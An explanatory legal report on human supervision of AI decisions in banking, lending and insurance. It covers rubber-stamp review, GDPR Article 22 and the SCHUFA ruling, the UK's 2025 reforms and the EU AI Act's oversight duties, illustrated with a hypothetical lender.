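# Human Supervision of AI Decisions in Financial Services and Liability for Their Failures

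## What is human supervision of an AI decision, and how does it bear on liability?

Human supervision of an AI decision is the work people do to check what an AI system produces, and to stop or correct it when it goes wrong. Banks, brokers, lenders and insurers use AI systems to score loan applicants, price policies, flag fraud and place trades. The law regulates most of these decisions, and legislators and regulators in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union often want a person involved. They differ on where in the process that person should be, and on what happens to the firm when the person is missing or does the job badly.

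*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberately monitoring a system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. The paper judges oversight's effectiveness by how far it makes harm less likely and less severe. A firm therefore has to assign particular people to the job and train them for it, and they need enough understanding to notice a problem and the power to act on it. The *Mills Review*, a study of AI in retail finance published in July 2026 by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator, gives a similar definition in its glossary. Neither definition is law, and the FCA warns that the glossary does not represent a fixed position.

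### One loan application

A hypothetical lender receives 20,000 loan applications a month, and its system automatically refuses 6,000 of them. Its four reviewers each have 120 hours a month for review.

An applicant fills in a loan form on the lender's website. The system collects data from the form, a credit reference agency and perhaps her bank account. A model uses the data to calculate a score, which estimates how likely she is to default. A rule compares the score with a threshold. Her score is below the threshold, so the system refuses the loan and sends her a notice. She can ask the lender to have someone review the case, and if that fails she can complain, first to the lender and then to an outside body such as an ombudsman or a court.

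People could act at almost every one of these points, the earliest of which comes before she applies. Someone chose the training data, may have tested the model for unequal effects on different groups, and set the threshold. These choices affect more applicants than any later review. If 2% of applicants score between the present threshold and a slightly lower one, lowering the threshold changes 400 outcomes a month, whereas reopening one file changes at most one.

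After the application arrives, a clerk could correct the data, for instance by removing a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. An underwriter could read the score alongside facts that the model lacks. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a bank where a loan officer weighs circumstances such as a recent job change or a temporary hardship, then approves or overrides the system's recommendation. The officer can also pause the system if they find systematic bias. The lender could hold each refusal until somebody signs it, or let refusals go out and give a reviewer the power to withdraw them.

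After the decision, a reviewer can reconsider the file and a complaints handler can reverse the outcome. An analyst can also read the month's refusals together to find patterns that no single file would show, such as a jump in refusals of self-employed applicants the week after a software update.

Gaube and colleagues sort this work into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at results in bulk and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. At the lender, the reviewer, the analyst and the compliance officer would handle these respectively. A lender can be good at one and bad at another. For example, four careful reviewers may each correct a few self-employed applicants' files without anyone noticing that the model is making errors for all self-employed applicants.

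### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop reviews and approves each output or action before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors a running system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Firms and regulators use both phrases loosely, and the words "in" and "on" do little to clarify the difference.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the image with a distinction based on cause and effect. A person in the loop is constitutive of the decision, meaning that no decision is made without that person's contribution. A person on the loop is corrective, meaning that the system makes decisions by default and the person can prevent, change or override them. They call the first a gate and the second a switch. The difference would show at the lender if all four reviewers were off sick, because refusals would pile up unsent with a gate but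 go out as usual with a switch.

The difference between approval and veto can be hard to see in practice. An older scale of automation, which engineers have used since 2000, places a computer that acts if a human approves just one step below a computer that acts unless the human vetoes in time, as a small increase in machine authority. Baum and Laux argue that the human's role has changed in kind, and the lender's case supports them. "Send when the reviewer clicks approve" and "send at five o'clock unless the reviewer objects" might look almost identical on a screen, but if the reviewer is inattentive, no refusals are sent under the first rule and all of them are sent under the second.

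Corrective supervision also varies with its timing. In the synchronous form, the person can step in before a particular decision takes effect. A lender that holds the day's refusals overnight for a batch check still has synchronous supervision, because the check comes before the refusals take effect. In the asynchronous form, someone audits past decisions and adjusts the system for the future. This may be excellent supervision of the model, but it does not by itself get a loan for an applicant who has already been refused. In the anticipatory form, someone sets limits in advance, for example by barring the system from refusing anyone whose credit file contains a disputed entry. Baum and Laux count this as supervision only if people revisit and revise the limits in light of how the system behaves; otherwise the limits are just part of the design.

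The classification also depends on which process is being classified. The reviewer who signs a refusal is in the loop for the refusal but has no part in producing the credit score. This matters legally because the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

### Approving everything and supervising nothing

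Suppose the lender, to be careful, requires a reviewer to approve every refusal. The four reviewers have 480 hours in total, which gives them 4.8 minutes for each of the 6,000 refusals, with no extra time for difficult cases or phone calls to applicants. If reviewing a file properly takes half an hour, they can do so for 960 files, or 16% of the refusals. They will probably read some files and click "approve" on the rest.

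Under Baum and Laux's definitions, these reviewers are still in the loop because each decision requires their sign-off, even if signing off has become routine. They are not overseers, because an overseer must be systematically prepared for the task and able to monitor consciously and intervene so as to reduce the risks substantially. A reviewer's sign-off can therefore be a necessary cause of every refusal in the month without the review changing any outcome. *The Mills Review* lists the usual reasons why review weakens: reviewers have too much to do, lack the right information, or rely too readily on the model's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes in-the-loop control as the strongest but slowest form of control, and one that turns into rubber-stamping as volume rises.

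The lender could spend the same 480 hours differently. It could let refusals go out by default, select 960 files for half an hour of review each (such as those close to the threshold or with conflicting data), and give the reviewers power to halt the system. Baum and Laux argue that this kind of on-the-loop supervision may protect people better than a perfunctory check before each decision takes effect, but their argument is conceptual and they measured nothing. The arrangement works only if the selection finds the files that contain mistakes, and 5,040 applicants a month would get a refusal that no one had reviewed.

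They go further and define oversight as an on-the-loop role. On this view, someone whose approval the process needs is part of the process and cannot oversee it in that capacity. One person can hold both roles, as the loan officer with the pause button does, but the roles conflict because the officer has to keep the queue moving while also questioning whether it should be moving at all. Baum and Laux suggest that the firm either put an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer or build the software to show the reviewer where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

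A court has no reason to adopt their definition, which is stricter than ordinary usage. Even without that definition, it is hard to dispute that evidence of a person's place in a process is not evidence of her effect on it.

The effect depends partly on how the reviewer forms her judgement. Baum and Laux distinguish cases in which a person could have reached the same view independently from those in which the system has shaped the view itself. A reviewer who reads the bank statements before she sees the score belongs to the first group. One who has worked from the scores for years may have come to assess risk in the model's terms, even when she overrides it. If so, she is a poor check on risks the model misses, however experienced and conscientious she is.

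The phrase "human in the loop" conveys none of this, which is why Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object to it in *Humanwashing*. They compare its use to greenwashing because it reassures people about a system without describing what the human does. They advise asking what effect the person has on the decisions and whether there is evidence of it. The law firm DLA Piper describes the same gap inside companies, where a governance document may keep a person "in the loop" while the workflow leaves that person little time or information. Wilson and colleagues would drop the metaphor altogether for deployed decision systems. That seems unlikely to happen, since so many policies and regulatory papers already contain it, but the causal definitions at least give it a meaning that can be checked.

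### Three kinds of liability

If the software update did go wrong, and the lender refused loans to 300 self-employed people who should have received them, three separate kinds of liability could follow.

A regulator may fine the firm, restrict its business or order it to put things right. The regulator usually considers whether the firm met its regulatory obligations, and can often act without proving that any particular customer lost money. The firm generally keeps this responsibility when it buys the model from someone else. The FCA expects firms to remain responsible for their services when they use third-party models.

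The firm may owe compensation to a customer or a counterparty. For a loan applicant, this depends mainly on the applicant's own loss. Someone who took a more expensive loan elsewhere can point to the extra cost as a loss. But an applicant who would have failed the lender's checks anyway may have nothing to claim, however bad the system was.

A regulator may also sanction a manager personally, with a fine or a ban from the industry. The UK has the most developed regime for this. Its Senior Managers Regime allocates regulated activities to named individuals, who must take reasonable steps to prevent breaches (Regulation Tomorrow, *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI and the future of retail financial services*, 2026). A manager's liability therefore depends on what they did and could have done. The firm can be liable even if its manager took every reasonable step to prevent the failure.

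At each level, those responsible for an outcome may lack control over it. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Firms similarly told the FCA that they expect to answer for outcomes, but that many of them have little sight of, or control over, the outside models they depend on.

### Four legal roles of supervision

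Supervision can enter the legal analysis in four ways.

- It can decide which rules apply. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a refusal that a person has really decided falls outside it.
- It can be a duty whose breach is itself a violation. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can sanction a brokerage for failing reasonably to supervise an employee who broke securities law.
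- It can be a defence. The same US statute protects a supervisor who had reasonable procedures for preventing and detecting the violation, and who followed them with no cause to think they were failing.
- It can reduce a penalty. When an EU data protection authority sets a fine, it has to consider the technical and organisational measures the firm had in place, and human review can be one of them.

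Under some rules, human supervision does not affect liability. A US lender that refuses credit, for example, must give the applicant its specific reasons, and a notice that gives the wrong reasons breaks the rule even if a human reviewer signed it.

The amount of supervision needed also varies. In a checklist on human intervention, the EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2026), advises matching oversight to the risk a system poses, with more formal and robust processes where the risk to people's rights is high. Someone refused credit can lose a home or a business, so a lender should not expect lighter oversight to be enough.

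The first role creates an awkward incentive, because a firm can gain merely by claiming that a person was involved. Wilson and colleagues find this incentive in the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which left out systems in which a human played a role. This gave firms a reason to say that there was a human in the loop without giving further details. The other three roles make the claim riskier, since they depend on what the supervision was like. If the lender argues that its reviewers decided all 6,000 refusals, it will have to defend decisions that each took under five minutes.

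## When does human review count as a real decision under data protection law?

A lender that argues its reviewers decided all 6,000 refusals usually wants to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". A refusal falls outside that wording only if a person actually decided it rather than merely signing it, so the argument depends on what the reviewers did and whether the lender can prove it.

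### The prohibition and its exceptions

Legislators worried about automated decisions long before banks used machine learning. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* that a French law of 1978 barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing, and that an EU directive of 1995 extended the idea to decisions about individuals in general. The current version is in the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018.

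Article 22 applies only to a decision about a person that rests solely on automated processing and has legal effects for that person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A loan refusal clearly has a large enough effect, because the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A small change in the price of an insurance policy would be harder to classify.

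In the SCHUFA case, the EU Court of Justice held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle and that nobody has to invoke it individually, although the article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to them (*Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). If the lender's refusals are solely automated and no exception covers them, all 6,000 are unlawful even if no applicant complains.

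There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Lenders have the most obvious interest in the contract exception, but it requires automation to be "necessary". EU regulators read that word narrowly and do not consider automation necessary if the firm has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. Proper review of every refusal would take the hypothetical lender 3,000 hours a month and require 25 reviewers instead of four. The lender would argue that automation is therefore necessary, but a regulator could answer that it only saves the lender money.

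The European Commission proposed to settle the point in lenders' favour in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025. Under the proposal, automation could count as necessary for a contract even where a person could have taken the same decision (EDRi, 2026). EDRi, a digital rights group, objects that this would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. Member states' governments seem to have had doubts too, since their first compromise draft appears to have dropped the change to Article 22's structure, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The prohibition remains in force for now. The governments agreed a negotiating position in October 2026, but talks on a final text must wait for the European Parliament to agree its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

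Relying on consent can also be difficult, because consent must be freely given. A lender that rejects every applicant who withholds consent may struggle to show that the others gave it freely.

A firm that relies on contract or consent for a solely automated decision must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It can base such a decision on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest laid down in law. This stricter rule affects a life insurer that screens medical histories more than it affects most lenders.

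The effect of human review under Article 22 therefore depends on when it happens. Review before a refusal takes effect can make it a human decision, to which the prohibition does not apply. Review afterwards, at the applicant's request, is a condition of automating lawfully, and a lender that offers only this has accepted that its decisions are solely automated. In Baum and Laux's terms, only a gate can take a decision out of Article 22, and not a switch used after the refusal has gone out, however good the person operating it. The EU AI Act's separate duty to oversee high-risk systems does not change this.

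### Telling a decision from a signature

The GDPR does not define "solely", but the EU's data protection authorities did so in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. The guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, so, as Rijo summarises, a reviewer who rubber-stamps every score does not take the decision out of Article 22. Under the guidelines, the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A firm also cannot escape the rule by fabricating human involvement, for instance by having someone routinely apply automatically generated profiles without any influence on the result.

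Each part of the test depends as much on working conditions as on the reviewer. Suppose the lender's reviewers can confirm a refusal with one click but need a manager's signature to reverse one. They have formal authority, but the procedure discourages them from using it. A reviewer with years of lending experience may not be competent for this job if nobody has told her what kinds of applicant the model misjudges. If her screen shows a score and a reason code but no bank statements, she cannot consider all the relevant data.

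The guidelines do not list time separately, but a reviewer with 4.8 minutes for a file that takes half an hour cannot consider everything relevant in it. Most of the lender's 6,000 refusals would therefore probably fail the test.

Uber removed several drivers from its platform for suspected fraud and said that its staff had reviewed their cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected it in April 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than a purely symbolic act. On the same day, the appeal court ordered Ola, a competing ride-hailing company, to explain how it used earnings profiles and fraud-probability scores in automated decisions about drivers' work and fares.

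The Uber ruling matters to lenders because Uber knew what its reviewers had done and lost because it failed to demonstrate it. The drivers did not have to prove what had happened inside Uber's offices, and could hardly have done so. This fits the GDPR's more general accountability rule, under which a firm must be able to show that it complies with the data protection principles.

In a later and much larger case against Uber, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026 after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had suspended drivers temporarily for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently for low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, explains that the authority treated these as solely automated decisions because no human intervened at all. The authority also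 found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed against the fine, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

The decision concerns drivers and may be overturned on appeal, but two of its features would carry over to finance. Even temporary suspensions were significant enough to count, because drivers lost income during them. A bank that automatically freezes an account on suspicion of fraud could face the same argument, unless it can rely on a law that authorises automated fraud prevention. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, also said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026), which confirms that the timing of review matters. The case is less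 useful on token review, because the authority found no human involvement in these deactivations and so did not need to decide how much is enough.

The test applies to each decision, so a single system can produce some decisions that are solely automated and others that are not. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, analyse a design in which a credit model withholds its prediction whenever it is too uncertain, and a loan officer decides the case unaided. The officer's involvement in those cases may well be meaningful, but if she routinely approves the model's confident predictions, those decisions may in substance be solely automated. Similarly, the lender that properly reviews 960 selected files and sends out the other 5,040 refusals without review has taken at most 960 decisions out of Article 22, and needs an exception for the rest.

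### SCHUFA and the lender whose staff decide

Many lenders buy a score from a credit agency instead of using their own model. Each company can then say that the other made the decision, or that no computer did. This was the situation in SCHUFA.

A German lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it refused to disclose which elements went into the score or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who refused to act. She challenged the refusal in the administrative court in Wiesbaden,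 which asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court found that SCHUFA's scoring met all three conditions of Article 22. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. Nobody disputed that the scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, and the Court concluded that the automation condition was met. The score also had a significant effect on the applicant, even though SCHUFA never refused anyone a loan, because the Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan in almost all cases. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself a solely automated decision.

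The Court also had a practical reason. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, an applicant could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA. She could ask the bank, but the bank would generally not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Treating the score itself as a decision lets her demand the explanation from SCHUFA. It also makes this kind of scoring unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted whether the German statute on scoring could provide one, because the statute regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

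The ruling's effect on the lender is less certain than many summaries suggest. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reads it to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because the people involved followed the score in almost every case. This fairly describes why the score counted as a decision. But no bank was a party to the case, and the Court did not examine what any bank's reviewers had done. As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use the scores. A lender can still argue that its own practice is different.

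To do so, it would have to look at what happens to applicants with low scores. Suppose that 6,000 applicants a month score below the agency's threshold and the lender's staff approve loans for 30 of them. A low score then leads to refusal in 99.5% of cases, and the lender would find it hard to deny that it draws strongly on the score. If the staff approved 1,200, the denial would be much more plausible. The Court did not say where between these two figures a lender stops drawing strongly on the score.

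But if the score is accurate, diligent reviewers will also refuse nearly everyone below the threshold. The lender's refusals would then count as human decisions under the regulators' guidelines, because competent people considered all the data, but the agency's score might still count as an automated decision under the Court's reasoning. Both conclusions can hold for the same loan application because SCHUFA concerned the agency's obligations, and the guidelines can be applied separately to the lender's.

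Whether the agency's score counts as a decision depends on how seriously lenders review their files, which the agency has little control over. It therefore has good reason to ask lenders what weight they give the score. Lenders should worry about the Court's remark that they generally do not know how an agency calculates its scores, because a reviewer who does not know the basis for the most influential number in the file will have trouble showing that she assessed it critically.

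The ruling adds less when a lender builds its own model. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection because three parties were involved. A lender that both scores and refuses the applicant has the relevant information and must give her the explanation itself. It must still show that its reviewers were meaningfully involved.

### What the applicant can find out

Anyone subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment suggested she could not afford it.

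The Court held that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, since few people could learn anything from it. The firm could instead show how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. Sargeant and colleagues cite the view of the Advocate General, who advises the Court, that the information should be complete enough, and give enough context, for the person to check the decision's accuracy. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests. It cannot simply refuse to answer, as SCHUFA had done with OQ. Rijo reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

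A useful answer from the hypothetical lender might be that the applicant scored 540 against a threshold of 580, that an unpaid debt of €900 lowered her score by 60 points, and that she would have passed without it. If the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, she can tell from this answer what to contest, which she could not do from a general leaflet about credit scoring.

Two German authorities have fined financial firms for not adequately explaining automated credit card refusals. In May 2023 the Berlin data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 after its algorithm rejected an application from a customer with a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank gave him only general information about its scoring procedure. The commissioner found that he could not sensibly contest the decision without reasons specific to his case. In 2025 the Hamburg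 authority fined a financial company €492,000 because it had automatically refused credit cards to several customers despite their good credit standing, and did not adequately meet its duties to inform them when they asked for the reasons.

In both cases, the authority fined the firm for what it told customers after an algorithm refused their applications, not for using the algorithm. Nothing in either case suggests that adding a reviewer who approved the refusals would have helped. These fines differ from Uber's partly because the GDPR ties the maximum fine to turnover, so the amounts are a poor guide to which breach is worse. Customers who suffered a loss may also be able to claim compensation under Article 82, even after the firm has been fined.

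A firm must give these explanations at least when its decision is solely automated. A lender that successfully claims its staff make the decisions may therefore avoid both the prohibition and the detailed explanation.

### The United Kingdom allows what the EU prohibits

The UK kept Article 22 after Brexit, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR from 5 February 2026. The new provisions do not apply retroactively (Erskine-Fox, *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*), so a lender cannot use them to defend refusals from 2025.

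Under the new rules, a firm can make most significant decisions by solely automated means. It still needs an ordinary lawful basis for using the data, such as its legitimate interests, but it no longer has to obtain explicit consent or show that automation is necessary for a contract. It must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, describes this as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy). Strict limits still apply to decisions based even partly on sensitive data. A UK lender could let its system refuse all 6,000 applicants, but a life insurer whose model uses medical records would still need to meet special conditions.

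The new law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It does not define "meaningful", but it requires firms to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling. This factor weighs against the lender, because a credit score is profiling and the lender's refusals depend heavily on the score. A minister can add detail by regulation.

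On 31 March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which covers when the rules apply, what each safeguard requires and what firms must tell people. It will feed into a statutory code of practice on AI. The draft gives "decision" a broad meaning, according to the law firm Wiggin, and this might leave room for treating a credit score as a decision in the UK too. UK courts can take the two Court of Justice rulings into account but need not follow them. According to a legal commentary published by Chambers, the ICO's position on recruitment is that human involvement must be active and genuine, and that the person must have the authority to change the outcome and be able to influence it before it takes effect. This is close to the EU regulators' test. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming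 in mid-November, so UK firms have so far had to apply an undefined term with the help of a draft.

The reform also narrowed the right to an explanation. Sargeant and colleagues point out that people in the UK can now demand meaningful information about the logic of a decision only if the safeguards apply to it. If the lender's reviewers are meaningfully involved in a refusal, the applicant loses this right along with the right to contest the decision under Article 22C.

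### Does the rule reward token reviewers?

In the EU, a firm that successfully claims human involvement no longer needs an exception, and in both the EU and the UK it can leave out the safeguards. Sargeant and colleagues argue that the UK rule therefore gives firms a reason to add a perfunctory reviewer, and that a human's formal presence may be enough to avoid safeguards the applicant needs. They regard the point as unsettled and expect government guidance to decide much of it. In a draft impact assessment from May, the ICO (2026) cites evidence that firms implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

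The law already disregards token reviewers. Under the guidelines, the Amsterdam ruling and the UK definition, a person's presence is not enough, and a firm that cannot prove its reviewer did more should lose if challenged. It would then be worse off than a firm that admitted to automation, because it has been taking automated decisions without the safeguards. An EU lender might also have no exception ready to justify the automation. A firm that understood this would see no legal advantage in using a token reviewer.

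This reply is convincing for cases that reach a court, but most never do. A refused applicant cannot see whether a reviewer spent half an hour or four seconds on her file, and a lender that considers itself outside Article 22 will not tell her that the decision was automated, so she has no particular reason to complain. The Uber fine required complaints from 171 drivers, made through a human rights organisation and two national regulators, and the events went back as far as 2018. A lender that expects no scrutiny may benefit from using a token reviewer for years.

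Openly automating refusals and offering a proper review to anyone who asks may be less work than lenders assume. If the UK lender did this and 10% of its 6,000 refused applicants asked for a review, half an hour per file would come to 300 hours a month, which its four reviewers could manage with time to spare. The UK reform has arguably weakened the incentive to pretend that humans make the decisions, because it made automation lawful without an exception, although critics of the Act mostly emphasise the incentive that remains. An EU lender has more to gain from pretending, because if it admits to automation, it must argue that automation is necessary or that applicants freely consented.

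Review on request benefits only people who ask for it. Confident, well-informed applicants are more likely to ask than those who assume the bank must be right. A lender that relied on this kind of review would need another way to find errors in the files of people who do not ask.

For firms that do claim human involvement, Sargeant and colleagues propose that reviewers record whether they agreed with the model and why, alongside a log of how uncertain the model was. They think requiring reasons is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but that researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions. A hurried reviewer could paste the same reason into every file, but a regulator would spot this more easily than rubber-stamping done by clicks alone.

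## When must a person approve an AI action first, and when is monitoring enough?

Data protection law sets the legal consequences of a person's involvement in a decision, but it does not tell a firm how closely to supervise the system behind it. In finance, the main rules that address supervision more directly are the EU AI Act, a framework for American bank examiners and the US brokerage regulator's guidance on AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human approval. None of them requires a person to approve every credit decision, payment or trade in advance. They match supervision to the damage a system could do, and mostly let the firm decide when that risk calls for prior approval.

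### What the EU AI Act expects of an overseer

Most of the EU AI Act's requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and places it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that buys a scoring system is a deployer, while one that builds its own and puts it into service is both.

Article 14 mainly concerns the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

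- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in the system's operation, or bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar

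Nothing on this list requires a person to approve an output before it takes effect. The fourth ability includes reversing an output, so a lender that sends refusals automatically and lets a reviewer withdraw them could probably satisfy it. Article 14 requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The legislators could evidently have written a similar rule for credit or insurance but did not.

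Article 14 of the AI Act requires that a person be able to stop the system (a "switch" in Baum and Laux's terms) and permits a setup in which a person approves each decision first (a "gate"). A lender that wants to keep its refusals outside Article 22 of the GDPR needs the gate as well. But the gate alone may not satisfy the AI Act. If the lender's four reviewers can approve or reject individual files but nobody can pause the system, they lack the fifth ability listed in Article 14.

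The Act requires oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which a firm uses it. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For the hypothetical lender, the provider might build a screen that shows which data most lowered an applicant's score, and instruct the lender to compare refusal rates each week across groups of applicants.

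This division has a weakness. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the second ability, criticises the Act for focusing on providers without adequately addressing how design and context cause over-reliance. A provider can put a warning on the reviewer's screen, but the lender decides how much time she has, which here was 4.8 minutes per file.

### Which financial systems are high-risk

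Two of the Act's high-risk categories cover private financial services: systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, and systems that assess risk and set prices for people in life and health insurance. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the first category is high-risk because credit scores determine people's access to money, housing, electricity and telecommunications, and can perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

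The European Commission has drafted guidelines on these boundaries. McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* reports that the draft defines evaluating creditworthiness as assessing a person's ability and willingness to pay for services or repay credit. Most of the examples below come from the Commission's *Essential Services*, and the entry on fraud is based on Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*.

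| What the system is for | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person for consumer credit or a mortgage | Yes | It supports a decision on an essential service |
| Producing a credit score that another company uses | Yes | The user of the score need not be the one running the system |
| Accepting and pricing applicants for life or health insurance | Yes | It assesses individual risk |
| Detecting fraud in lending, as its main purpose | No | The Act makes an exception |
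| Watching for signs of default after the loan is made | No | It serves internal monitoring only |
| Valuing collateral | No | It assesses the asset and not the person |
| Lending to investors against their securities | No | The Commission does not regard this credit as essential |
| Handling complaints about a credit or insurance decision | No | It is a separate stage, unless the system reassesses creditworthiness |
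| Handling health insurance claims | No | It neither assesses risk nor sets a price |

A system remains high-risk even when a person makes the decision. The Commission's first example is a score that merely supports a loan decision, whoever makes it. A lender therefore gains nothing here by exaggerating what its reviewers do, whereas under Article 22 meaningful review changes the legal position.

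The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that summarises medical reports for a public healthcare benefits official, who must review the relevant information herself before deciding. A tool that summarises bank statements for an underwriter might qualify for similar reasons, but the exemption would be much harder to argue for if the tool also rated the applicant.

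The fraud exception depends on the system's main intended purpose. If a lender uses one system both to detect stolen identities and to score applicants, the exception applies only if fraud detection takes precedence over every other use. According to Mondaq, systems for detecting money laundering are also ordinarily outside the high-risk class, unless they also evaluate creditworthiness. Life and health insurers have no equivalent exception. William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services* explains that a pricing system that can also help detect fraud remains high-risk, unless the fraud function is really a separate system with its own purpose.

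These boundaries can produce odd results. A health insurer needs Article 14 oversight for the system that sets a patient's premium but not for the one that refuses to pay for her operation, even though the refusal may harm her far more. A system that freezes a customer's account on suspicion of fraud is probably not high-risk either. Article 22 of the GDPR would still protect the person affected if the refusal or the freeze counts as a solely automated decision.

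### What a deployer must do, and how banks differ

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the lender, as a deployer, to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". This resembles the GDPR's test for meaningful involvement, and "support" arguably includes enough time for each file. The lender remains free to organise its own staff, so the Act does not specify whether it should employ four reviewers or 25.

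A deployer must also monitor the system in line with the instructions, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and tell the provider or distributor and the relevant authority without undue delay. So if the lender's analyst found that an update had made the model refuse far more disabled applicants, the lender could not wait until the next release to deal with the problem.

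Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. This partly closes the gap that the GDPR leaves when a lender considers its refusals human decisions, because applicants would at least learn that such a system was involved.

If EU financial services law already regulates the internal governance of a bank or other financial institution, the institution fulfils the AI Act's monitoring obligation by complying with those governance rules. It keeps the AI system's logs with the records it already maintains under financial law. This concession is presumably meant to spare banks a second set of procedures. It does not cover the duty to assign competent overseers. Because it refers only to "the monitoring obligation", a cautious bank would assume that it must also still suspend a dangerous system and report serious incidents. A credit agency or lender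 that is not subject to such governance rules cannot use the concession.

For a bank, therefore, much depends on what its financial supervisor regards as good governance. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which writes rules for banks in the EU, has been discussing this with national authorities. Its head of digital finance, Ruta Merkeviciute, said in an interview in May 2026 that when banks use AI to assess credit, people should check the results at numerous points, not only at the end of a long chain of AI processes. Her colleague Alain Otaegui accepted a high degree of automation in identity checks and fraud detection but wanted banks to keep "at least some minimum level of human on the loop" (Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs*). These were comments to a journalist, not rules, but they suggest that the EBA's staff expect closer human involvement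 in lending than in fraud screening, much as the AI Act does.

None of the high-risk duties applies to credit scoring or insurance pricing yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. This law came out of the same Digital Omnibus package as the proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties were delayed because technical standards were not ready and national authorities were late in setting up their systems for enforcing the Act.

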